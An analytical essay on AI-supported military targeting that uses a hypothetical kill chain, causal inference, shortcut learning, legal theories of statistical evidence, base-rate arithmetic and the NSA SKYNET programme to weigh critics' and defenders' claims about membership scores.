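# Statistical prediction and factual grounds in AI-supported targeting decisions

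## What targeting support tools do and what the dispute is about

A decision support system is software that gives a person analyses, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. A navigation app, for example, proposes a route that the driver can take or ignore. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, to work out how far an aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel or to pick out incoming objects for an air defence crew. Many newer tools use machine learning, in which software derives rules from past examples, and some now inform decisions about whom or what to attack. In targeting, a recommendation is a tool's proposal to treat a person, object or place as a target.

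Reports of such tools in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran have started a dispute about how much weight a tool's recommendation deserves. Critics say that a recommendation expresses a correlation (two things tend to occur together, for whatever reason) and is not based on evidence about the particular person or building or on an understanding of causes. Defenders answer that it is one input among several, that people also judge by patterns, and that a human makes the decision. Both arguments depend heavily on which software is being discussed and when in the targeting process it is used.

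### From satellite image to strike decision

Military doctrine treats targeting as a cycle. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute condense several published doctrines into four phases. Staff set the goals; analysts identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack; a unit finds the target and attacks it; and staff assess the result. In practice the phases overlap, and staff may return to earlier ones. Support tools can be used in any phase, although Blanchard and Bruun regard their use in setting goals as more an aspiration than a reality so far.

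An autonomous weapon is used only in the attack phase. Once activated, it identifies, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. A decision support system only produces information, so a false identification does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. The same equipment can serve as either. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires.

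*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* (2026), an interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and the AI Now Institute, a research institute, uses an invented building to show where software is used in targeting. Both organizations are critics of military AI and chose the details accordingly. But the functions they describe also appear in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a more neutral catalogue that the researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

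In the story, an army is watching a town in enemy territory. Its algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in one month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The software uses anomaly detection, which means it compares the images with a baseline of normal activity and flags departures from it. The alert contains no information about what the trucks are carrying.

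The army now draws a virtual fence around the building and tracks every phone that crosses it. A phone enters and sends a text message, which the system intercepts and translates. The analyst on shift can see the original but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which set off an emergency protocol. The system then matches the SIM card with a telephone company's registration data, which lists a 30-year-old man named Christo. Intelligence officers call combining separate sources in this way "fusion".

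The army's software uses call records, social media connections and face recognition cameras to rate residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force. Christo has a seven, and the system classifies everyone at seven or above as a member. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating because the threat counts as imminent. Christo's file contains some social media posts, six calls in two weeks to members of the enemy force, three journeys near one of its bases, and a calculation that members make up about 30 per cent of his Facebook connections. The analyst reads part of the file and confirms the rating. The system writes an intelligence report, and command approves it and sends a drone. The drone's image software identifies crates and four figures that it classifies as men of military age based on their size and gait. The analyst urgently recommends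 a strike.

Other tools can be used before anyone fires. If several of the twelve sites would need the same aircraft, prioritisation software can rank them. Another program estimates civilian harm. The operator enters the type of weapon, how it will be delivered, the type of target, and the civilians and civilian objects nearby, and the program returns a score. In many modern militaries, if the score is above a set level, a more senior officer must make the decision. Holland Michel notes in the ICRC report that older tools of this kind may miss people walking or driving past. The estimate also relies on the results of earlier steps. Once the four people loading the trucks have been entered as fighters, the program no longer counts them as civilians.

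Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and one of the critics, refers to this dependence when she describes the process as a series of algorithms "chained together" in the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026). Holland Michel uses the term "cascading error" for a small early failure that passes into every later step.

### How a model arrives at a score

The seven beside Christo's name comes from training data, the past examples from which a model learns its patterns. To train a model to recognise missiles in photographs, for example, people first collect many pictures and label each one "missile" or "not a missile". The model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program feeds in a picture, compares the formula's output with the label, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the output would have been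 closer. It repeats this over the whole collection until further changes bring little improvement. Given a new picture, the finished formula returns a number that reflects how well the picture matches those labelled "missile".

Nobody writes down what a missile looks like for the newer targeting software. The ICRC contrasts this with older rule-based software, such as a program that calculates an aircraft's range, in which a programmer has set out every step and the same input always gives the same output. Such rules are easy to follow but work poorly on problems that nobody can spell out in advance, which is the main reason armies want the newer software.

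In Christo's case, the examples would be people the army had already recorded as members or non-members of the enemy force, and the model would look for combinations of calls, contacts and movements that separate the two groups. If *x* is everything the system holds about a resident, *f* is the finished formula and *t* is the threshold score, the system marks the resident as a member when *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*. The data and training determine *f*, but people choose *t*. If a commander raises the threshold from seven to eight, Christo drops off the list, and lowering it to six instead adds some of his neighbours, although nobody has learned anything new about any of them. A lower threshold catches more real fighters but also produces more false positives, people the system wrongly marks as members.

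Many systems express the score as a percentage. The ICRC gives the example of a tool that reports with "85% confidence" that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and proposes long-range artillery. Such a figure corresponds to a real frequency (85 tanks in every 100 such vehicles) only if someone has checked it against vehicles in similar conditions.

### Database, classifier, language model

Three kinds of software contributed to the case against Christo. Matching his SIM card to a name was a database lookup. A lookup returns a stored record, which may be false or out of date (he may have lent somebody the phone), but an analyst can open the record and find out where it came from. His score came from a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. The software calculated this score from other information, so the analyst has no record of membership to open.

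The translation came from a language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. A language model learns from huge quantities of text to predict which fragment of text comes next, and by repeating this it can translate a message or summarise a file. It usually produces prose without a score or threshold, and a fabricated sentence can read exactly like an accurate one. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf distinguishes the purpose-built models that armed forces used until a few years ago, which learned one task from data about that task, from the general language models now used in decision support systems. The general models combine satellite images, social media feeds and intercepted messages into a recommendation. Her example is the Maven Smart System, the American military's targeting platform.

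*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) complains that most criticism is about "AI" in general, when the word covers many types of system, each with its own limitations. This complaint is fair, and it matters for Lavender, the most disputed of the Israeli tools. In a statement to the Guardian, reported by Fortune (2024), the Israeli military said that it uses no system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. *The Destruction in Gaza Is What the Future of AI Warfare Looks Like* (Yildirim, 2025) describes it as software that calculates a percentage score for each person. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether Lavender is a lookup tool or a classifier.

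### Three legal duties

The law of armed conflict applies whatever software an army uses. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. A community centre is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Verification is the duty to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is lawful, which in the story would include finding out what is in the crates. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects.

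The ICRC accepts that commanders may use computer analyses to inform these judgements but insists that people must make them. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), raises the related concern that such tools turn complex legal and ethical judgements into "numeric thresholds and statistical models".

### What the critics claim

Critics tend to run three claims together, and they need separate treatment because they call for different evidence.

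One objection is that the outputs are predictions. Khlaaf told Yildirim, a reporter for Gizmodo, "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions," a remark her institute has since republished. In the story, a formula has estimated that Christo belongs to the enemy force, but nobody has observed it. Human Rights Watch (2024) made an early version of the objection when it found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations". In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the organisation put the objection in legal terms, saying that militaries risk letting probabilistic outputs replace the qualitative judgements that the law demands.

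Another claim is that the patterns a model learns are not causes. If the phones of known fighters often pass near a certain base, a model will raise the score of anyone whose phone does the same, including the man who delivers bread there. The model has found a real pattern but contains no account of why it holds. Blanchard and Bruun describe target lists that arise this way, when data on a person's daily habits correlates with data on people already under suspicion. The claim has no single well-known author. Khlaaf comes close to it in the Democracy Now! interview, where she argues that a model understands nothing beyond its training and will fail in situations it does not recognise. In "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, American forces attacked people because of how they behaved, without confirming who they were. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls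 the trigger?* (2026) argues that a model trained on data from those campaigns could repeat the same mistakes.

The remaining claim is that users cannot see the grounds. According to the same Responsible Statecraft essay, the law assumes that an attacker can state the factual basis for believing a target to be lawful, whereas an officer who approves a machine's output is ratifying "a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect". Those premises are the weights of hundreds of millions of parameters. Christo's analyst could, however, see the calls, the posts and the journeys. The file did not show how those items added up to seven, or whether the man it described would still have scored seven without the Facebook friends.

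### What the defenders answer

The Israeli military has given the fullest official reply. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) maintains that its tools "cannot constitute the sole basis for identifying a target". One of them, Habsora, or "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other objects for investigation. The IDF says that an analyst must examine each suggestion against the sources behind it and that an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an outside commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, also judged it much more likely that the machines find patterns in the data and that people create the actual target.

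Defenders can also say that human analysts infer from patterns. This argument has no obvious proponent either, since the IDF makes the more modest claim that its tools reduce the risk of errors, but the ICRC report contains material that supports it. Holland Michel writes that military intelligence "often relies on supposition to fill in the blanks". In his example of network analysis, a suspect receives far more calls than anyone else in a group, which may be taken as evidence that this person leads it. An analyst could draw that inference by hand, and it would rest on a correlation. Defenders can also cite signature strikes, because people chose targets by pattern before these models were used to do so. On this view, the fair comparison for a model is the analyst it assists, including that analyst's guesswork and fatigue.

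Finally, a person must approve a recommendation before anyone acts on it, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. The IDF reserves the decision for an operational commander other than the officer who identified the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said of the American tools in a video message that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) bases the same point on doctrine, under which commanders keep authority over which risks are acceptable.

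Khlaaf calls the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary information or despite having it. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) use the word "support" because it is widely used, but warn that it presupposes that the software helps the person who decides.

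## What a correlation can show about a particular target

Critics object that a model like the one behind Christo's score does not explain why its patterns hold. For some purposes this hardly matters. Places with more storks tend to have more births, and Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, accept that a stork count might help to predict the birth rate quite well. Breeding more storks, however, would not raise the birth rate. Some questions in targeting require only a prediction, while others require knowing what effect an action would have.

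### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about data into three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns what seeing one thing suggests about another. It is written P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that one has observed *x*. A shop's sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. In targeting, good records of past cases can show how likely a man with Christo's phone records is to belong to the enemy force.

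The next level up is intervention, which concerns what will happen if somebody acts. Pearl writes this as P(*y* | do(*x*)), where do(*x*) means that someone sets *x* rather than merely observing it. The shop's old records cannot show what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers would react and earlier price rises came in different circumstances. An army faces this kind of question when it considers whether destroying a town's community centre will reduce rocket fire from the town.

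Counterfactuals, at the top of Pearl's causal hierarchy, concern what would have happened if things had gone differently. P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′) is the probability that *y* would have followed from *x*, given that *x*′ actually happened and *y*′ followed. For example, if the army destroyed the centre and the rockets stopped, a counterfactual question is whether they would have stopped anyway. Pearl argues that passive observation cannot answer a question about an intervention, "regardless of how big the data", and that even a controlled experiment cannot settle a counterfactual.

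An invented record shows the difficulty with interventions. An army has data on 100 weeks, 50 of them during enemy offensives and 50 quiet. It bombed the town in 40 of the offensive weeks but in only 10 of the quiet ones. Rockets followed in 80 per cent of offensive weeks and 20 per cent of quiet weeks, whether or not the army had bombed. In the records as a whole, then, rockets followed 34 of the 50 weeks with bombing (68 per cent) and 16 of the 50 weeks without (32 per cent). A model that predicts rocket fire would be right to treat bombing as a warning sign. A commander who concluded that bombing provokes rockets would be wrong, since it made no difference in either kind of week. The correct calculation takes the rate for each kind of week and weights it by how common that kind of week is:

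P(rockets | do(bomb)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

Without bombing, the answer is also 0.5. But to calculate this, the army must already know that offensives influence both the bombing and the rockets, and that nothing else does. It cannot confirm this from its records. In Pearl's three-variable example of this kind, no pattern in the data could even be evidence against the assumption.

Counterfactual questions, about what would have happened otherwise, are harder still. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, imagine an excellent trial in which 30 per cent of headaches clear up within half an hour with aspirin and 12 per cent without it. Ann took aspirin and her headache went. From the trial, we can conclude only that the probability that the aspirin was responsible is between 60 and 100 per cent. Of every 100 people like Ann, 30 recover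 with aspirin. At most 12 of those 30 would have recovered without it, so at least 18 recovered because of it, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit is 100 per cent because the 12 who recover without aspirin might all be people who would not recover with it. A larger trial would not narrow this range. An officer who credits a strike with the quiet that followed faces the same question, with no trial to go on.

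Part of Pearl's argument is out of date. He wrote in 2018 that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, but language models now often answer them sensibly. In Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, Pearl explains that these models train on text by people who already understand causes, and can extract some of that understanding. A language model may well give a decent account of what happens when an army bombs a bridge, but it has no such text to explain why Christo rang a particular number. Pearl's limit also still applies in full to a classifier that has only records of calls and movements.

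### When the cause matters

A classifier can recognise a launcher in a photograph without a causal model. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten digit. A person's intention to write a 7 moves the pen and produces the image, so in a sense the label causes the image. A launcher similarly causes its own image by reflecting light or radar into a sensor. The classifier infers the cause from the effect, using a correlation that this physical process creates, but it doesn't need to model the process itself.

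Sublime (2024), in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to this reasoning from effects back to causes. In Sublime's medical example, diseases cause symptoms, but a model treats the symptoms as what determines the disease. Doctors also reason from symptoms to diseases, so the objection is too strong as stated. But Sublime is right that a doctor who knows how each disease produces its symptoms can then choose a test to tell two candidates apart. Similarly, an analyst who wonders why unmarked trucks visit a disused building can find out whether they drive on to a bakery or a barracks. The anomaly alert alone gives the analyst no basis for choosing what to check.

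The launcher's image also helps only if the model uses it. Training favours any feature that correlates with the label, including one that merely happened to accompany it in the examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this shortcut learning, and defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. For example, a model that seems to recognise cows may be recognising grass, in which case it will miss a cow on a beach. Another model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that appeared on the scan. Combined with each hospital's pneumonia rate, this gave fairly good predictions without much information about pneumonia.

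Ordinary testing does not catch the problem because developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, so whatever accompanied the label in one accompanies it in the other. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. A network can rely on the background of military radar images in the same way. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested a network on images with the vehicle blanked out, and it still identified the correct vehicle type, out of ten, 73 per cent of the time. Larger datasets have not removed the problem. According to *Partition-Aware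 Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), large models that combine images and text still report absent objects, partly because those objects often appear against similar backgrounds.

Animals and people also rely on incidental cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that appeared to distinguish fine shades of colour in a maze but turned out to be smelling the paint. People recognise things faster in their usual surroundings, but missing context hinders them much less than it hinders machines.

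Phone contacts are a harder case than photographs. A man may call members of an armed group because he belongs to it, but also because of marriage, a debt or a shared football team. Even if the model uses exactly the feature its designers intended, such as six calls in two weeks, a list of numbers and times does not show why he made the calls.

Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use, adds to the trouble. The way a launcher produces its image stays the same from one town to the next. What changes is how many launchers there are, and by Bayes' rule this changes what a picture is worth:

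P(launcher | image) = P(image | launcher) × P(launcher) / P(image)

Someone who knows that the launcher causes the image knows which term to correct. With phone contacts, the first term on the right can change too, because fighters who discover that the army tracks phones leave them at home, while families who have fled bombing move from house to house and borrow SIM cards, much as fighters used to. Pearl argues that associations alone cannot show which learned patterns such a change has broken, and experience outside the military suggests that the consequences can be serious. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis that, in outside tests, missed 67 per cent of the patients who had it while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all patients. Retraining on fresh data can help even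 if nobody understands the causes, but someone has to label that data correctly.

### Labels that come from earlier decisions

An army may base the label "member" on a capture or a confession, or only on an analyst's judgment. A model trained on labels of the second kind predicts whom analysts would judge to be members.

Suppose analysts have listed several delivery drivers as members because they often visit enemy bases. The model learns the association and gives other drivers high scores. Reviewers with three minutes per case confirm most of them. These drivers are added to the file, so the next version of the model trains on data that labels even more drivers as members. If the army tests this version against its own file, the measured accuracy may well have improved. Mistakes in the other direction also persist, because a real fighter with a low score is not investigated and stays on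 file as a civilian.

Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in courts, hospitals and welfare offices, where a tool learns from past decisions and outcomes, then changes how officials decide, which changes later outcomes. All their cases are civilian, and the military loop sketched here is an inference from how training works, not a measured effect. There is reason to expect the loop to be worse in war, because a court that releases a defendant finds out whether he comes back for trial, while an army that kills a man often never learns who he was and may record him as a fighter because of the model's score. To break the loop, the army needs labels that depend neither on the model nor on the people who review its output, such as captured membership lists.

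### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

Lawyers and philosophers were arguing about numbers like Christo's seven long before the software existed. In a hypothetical case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), a taxi weaving across the road forces a Mrs Smith into a parked car. She could see that it was a taxi but not its colour. Six out of ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab. That 60 per cent meets the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a claim be more probable than not, yet most people are reluctant to make Red Cab pay.

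The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. In another of Thomson's cases, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man called Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills Summers. The probability that Tice fired it is 95 per cent, but it still seems wrong to convict him of murder on that basis.

Thomson suggests that people find individualised evidence lacking in these cases. She explains this as evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact it supports. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked red. The evidence can also help to explain the fact. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening and the party had turned into a drunken brawl, this would help to explain why one of its taxis caused the crash. Or the evidence and the fact may have a common cause, as when a red taxi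 with an apparently drunk driver hits another car four blocks further on. The proportion of red taxis in town has none of these connections with the crash. Thomson accepts that numbers can sometimes be individualised evidence. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial make-up from the local population, the figures can be individualised evidence for a rejected applicant, since an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection.

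Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, reject the causal theory of knowledge that they see behind Thomson's account. They ask whether a belief is sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. Suppose only ten of the thousand spectators in a stadium bought tickets. A court that convicts John, one of the spectators, of gatecrashing on this figure alone would also have convicted him if he had bought a ticket. A court that relies on a video of him climbing the fence would probably not have convicted him in that case, because there would have been no such video.

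Philosophers have produced many counterexamples to sensitivity as a condition of knowledge, and Enoch and colleagues claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a related property, safety, which roughly requires that the belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend the sensitivity account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. The conclusions about the cases below are the same under either property.

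### A hundred men and one rocket launcher

A hundred men leave a compound. The army knows that 95 are fighters and five are cooks and drivers, but they all look alike from the air. An operator picks one of the men, and there is a 95 per cent chance that he is a fighter. Elsewhere, an observer sees a man carrying a rocket launcher, and such sightings have proved right 95 times in 100.

The operator would have believed the same thing about the chosen man if he had been a cook, because nothing the operator saw depended on whether he was a fighter or a cook. If the other man had been carrying a length of pipe, the observer would most probably have seen a pipe. The sighting is therefore individualised and sensitive, unlike the 95 per cent figure for the compound.

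But the distinction may matter little to the people killed, because the number of mistakes is the same in both cases. An attack on all hundred men kills five who were not fighters, and acting on a hundred sightings leads to five mistaken attacks.

One answer is that a false sighting can be investigated and its cause corrected. Enoch and colleagues observe that it calls for an explanation, such as bad light or a dirty lens. The cooks in the compound died with everything working as planned, so there is no fault to find. Another answer concerns what people can do to stay safe. Enoch and colleagues ultimately defend the legal distinction by appeal to incentives, and the gatecrasher case suggests why. A spectator whom the court will convict with or without a ticket has no reason to buy one. Anyone can avoid carrying a rocket launcher, but the cook is no safer for not fighting. He could perhaps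 find work elsewhere, while a man whose score is high because of his brothers has no such option.

These philosophers were writing about courts. A court punishes someone for a past act and can usually wait for better evidence, whereas an attacker acts on what a person or building is now, and people may die if the attacker holds fire. Thomson's account has some room for this difference. She argues that the more someone's loss from relying on a false claim would exceed their loss from failing to rely on a true one, the surer one must be before vouching for the claim. In her example, if a friend merely wants a snack, one can say there is chicken in the icebox because one put it there this morning. If something terrible will happen should the chicken be gone, one should check first.

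### Testing an image match and a membership score

An image match passes both tests if the launcher's own pixels produced the high score, because the launcher then caused the output and the score would have been low without it. If the model relied on the background, the match fails both tests, even though the displayed confidence may be exactly the same. An army can investigate what the model relied on by editing the launcher out of its test images and running the same model again. The results need careful interpretation because, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns, accuracy can fall for reasons other than reliance on the background.

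It also matters which fact the match is evidence of. Thomson notes that Mrs Smith's testimony is individualised evidence that a taxi caused her accident, but not that a red taxi did, because being red has nothing to do with looking like a taxi. In the Airwars story, the drone's software identified crates and four men of military age. That is good evidence that crates and men were there, but the picture would have looked the same if the crates had held flour and the men had been porters.

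The evidence behind the membership score has to be examined piece by piece. Christo's six calls might count as individualised evidence on Thomson's account, since membership would explain them. Their weight depends on what else would explain them, so they are weak evidence in a town where half the residents have a cousin in the enemy force. Thomson makes the same point about taxis. The more private cars on the road are disguised as taxis, the less a car's appearance shows that it is one.

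Christo's age and sex show a gap in Thomson's account. Recruiters look for young men, so being a man of 30 is among the causes of membership, yet hardly anyone would call it evidence about Christo in particular. Thomson relies on the word "appropriate" to rule this out, but she explains the word with examples and gives no rule. Sensitivity handles the case better, because Christo would still be 30 and male if he had never joined anything.

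The score as a whole is sensitive to Christo's membership if he would have got less than seven had he not been a member. The army can easily run the formula again without his Facebook connections and see whether he still gets a seven, but this only shows what the score depends on, not whether he would have had different friends as a civilian. To estimate that, the army would need to score residents whom it knows to be civilians and who resemble him in family, street and job. If one in a hundred of them scores seven or more, the score is sensitive to membership, but if sixty do, it mostly measures where people live and whom they are related to.

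### What defenders can say about evidence

Defenders of such tools can correctly reply that all evidence is probabilistic. Enoch and colleagues give the example of a witness who identifies a bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company and is right about 70 per cent of the time. Of every hundred buses she identifies as Blue Bus buses, about thirty belong to someone else. Her testimony is as much a matter of frequencies as Blue Bus's 70 per cent share of the buses in the area. An analyst's reading of a drone video also has an error rate, whether or not anyone has measured it. So the fact that a tool's output is only a probability is not an objection to it. But the reply does not address the contrast between the witness and the market share, because the example gives both the same probability.

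A more serious reply is that individualised evidence can be less reliable than a statistic. Thomson accepts this about eyewitnesses, and says that individualised evidence is valuable for some reason other than raising the probability. Enoch and colleagues raise the objection even though it counts against their own side. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on philosophically respectable evidence, or one that relies on whatever works and convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Similarly, if one army attacks only on sightings and is wrong 15 times in 100, and another attacks on scores and is wrong five times in 100, a civilian in the town should prefer the second army, other things being equal.

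This seems to be the defenders' best argument, and it holds if the error rates are accurate. But an army that measures them against its own file of members learns only how closely the model's output matches the file. The choice is also rarely all-or-nothing, because an army can use a score to decide where to look and then investigate.

The remaining reply concerns reference classes, the groups from which one takes a frequency. Any case belongs to many of them. Suppose that 4 per cent of the young men in Christo's town are members of the enemy force. Among those who call members as often as he does, the figure is 40 per cent. Among frequent callers with a brother in the force, it is only 10 per cent, because the brother accounts for most of the calls. All three figures can be correct, and if Christo has a brother in the force, he belongs to all three groups. Narrowing the group further does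 not settle which figure applies to him, because the narrowest group contains only Christo and so provides no frequency.

Critics can object that any score's accuracy depends on which cases are counted. Defenders can answer that this problem affects human witnesses equally, and Enoch and colleagues set it aside for that reason. The witness in the bus example may be right 70 per cent of the time overall, but much less often at dusk or at a distance.

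The effort people put into finding the relevant conditions can vary. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) examines programs that estimate how strongly a DNA sample implicates a defendant. More than twenty factors affect how well these programs work, including the amount of DNA and the number of people who contributed to the sample. In one 2016 case, two leading programs reached different conclusions from the same sample. Abebe and colleagues propose that defence lawyers should choose the measure of error and the test inputs most like their client's case. Nobody does this for Christo. The analyst has three minutes, and Christo's reference class is whatever resulted from the developers' data.

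### The objection that remains

The objection that targeting tools rely on mere correlations is too broad. It would rule out most eyewitnesses, as well as a well-tested image classifier, whose correlations exist because launchers produce images of launchers. A narrower objection holds when an army would have believed the same thing about a target even if the target had been civilian, or when nobody has checked whether it would have. This objection applies to membership scores based mainly on family and neighbourhood, and to image models that no one has tested on launchers in unfamiliar places or on familiar places without launchers. Forecasts of what a strike will achieve have a separate weakness, because they cannot be derived from records of past strikes without assumptions about causes.

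A score of seven may be a good reason to send a drone to look at a building, since little is lost if the building is empty. The same score is a weaker justification for firing on the building, because a life may depend on whether the target has been correctly identified. The threat of an imminent launch makes waiting more dangerous, and on Thomson's account that can justify acting on weaker grounds, but it does not make the score any more sensitive to what is in the crates.

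## What error rates mean when few people are lawful targets

If someone tells a commander that the system behind Christo's score is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they could mean its false positive rate, which is the share of people outside the enemy force whom the system marks. They could also mean the share of marked people who do not belong to the force. Developers can estimate the false positive rate by running the system on people known to be civilians, but a commander deciding whether to strike needs the second figure. The two can differ greatly when few of the people screened are members. The same ambiguity arises with any published error rate, including the 10 per cent reported for Lavender.

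### From a false positive rate to precision

Precision is the share of marked people who really are members. By Bayes' rule, it equals the number of members the system marks divided by the number of people it marks altogether:

P(member | marked) = P(marked | member) × P(member) / [P(marked | member) × P(member) + P(marked | non-member) × P(non-member)]

Suppose an army screens a region of 1,000,000 people with a system that detects 90 per cent of members and wrongly marks 1 per cent of non-members. If 30,000 people in the region are members, the system marks 27,000 of them and 9,700 of the 970,000 non-members. Its precision is 27,000 out of 36,700, or about 74 per cent.

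The army then uses the same system in a quieter region of the same size, where only 3,000 people are members. The system marks 2,700 members and 9,970 civilians, so its precision is about 21 per cent, and almost four in five of the people it marks are civilians. Both error rates are the same as before. Precision is lower only because the base rate, the share of the screened population who are members, has fallen from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

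The army can improve precision by raising the threshold. With invented but plausible figures for the quieter region, the trade-off against missed fighters might look like this:

| Threshold score | Members marked (of 3,000) | Non-members marked (of 997,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,910 | 49,850 | 5.5% |
| 7 | 2,700 | 9,970 | 21% |
| 8 | 1,800 | 997 | 64% |

Raising the threshold from seven to eight removes about 9,000 civilians from the list, along with 900 fighters. Bayes' rule can't be used to decide whether the higher threshold is better, because the answer depends on what happens to people on the list. A threshold of six might be reasonable if the army only reviews their files, but a strike on everyone marked at that threshold would kill about 17 civilians for every fighter.

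### Why a second indicator may add little

Defenders of these tools say that the output is one input among several, and further inputs can help. Suppose a second indicator is as accurate as the first and independent of it, so that it is no more likely to wrongly mark a civilian whom the first wrongly marked than any other civilian. In the quieter region, about 100 civilians and 2,430 members would trigger both indicators. Requiring both would raise precision from 21 to 96 per cent.

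Indicators calculated from the same phone records are rarely independent. A man who delivers bread to a base travels there often, and those trips also bring his phone close to fighters' phones. If half the civilians who trigger the first indicator also trigger the second, nearly 5,000 civilians are still flagged and precision is only 33 per cent. If the second indicator repeats the first, precision stays at 21 per cent. An analyst who sees both indicators in a file cannot tell from that alone how much they overlap. In Christo's file, the six calls and the Facebook connections could both come from one sociable cousin.

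### SKYNET

SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Edward Snowden leaked two presentations about it. The NSA had reason to look for couriers because the CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one through his calling patterns (The Intercept, 2015). The programme used metadata, which records who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

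NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides, describes a search of about 55 million phones using 80 features of their owners' calls and travel. The analysts had only seven phones belonging to known couriers. They trained a classifier on six of these and 100,000 random phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers, then checked whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this, leaving out each of the seven in turn. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones. After the analysts added more phones to the training data, this rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

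These rates are much less certain than they look. Half of seven couriers is three or four people, and Simply Statistics' *Autonomous killing machines won't look like the Terminator* (2015) points out that having so few true positives probably distorts the measured error rates. The extra training data reduced false alarms by a factor of more than 20, but the results got slightly worse on another NSA measure, which reflects how close the couriers came to the top of the ranking. The analysts had collected the extra phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns, so the model was learning partly from analysts' earlier suspicions about travel.

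Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports a different criticism from Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. He said the assessment was worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records used to train it. The NSA avoided this problem with the seven couriers, because analysts left each one out of the training data before testing the model on that courier. The criticism could still apply to the 100,000 random phones, since the slides do not make clear whether analysts used the same phones for training and testing.

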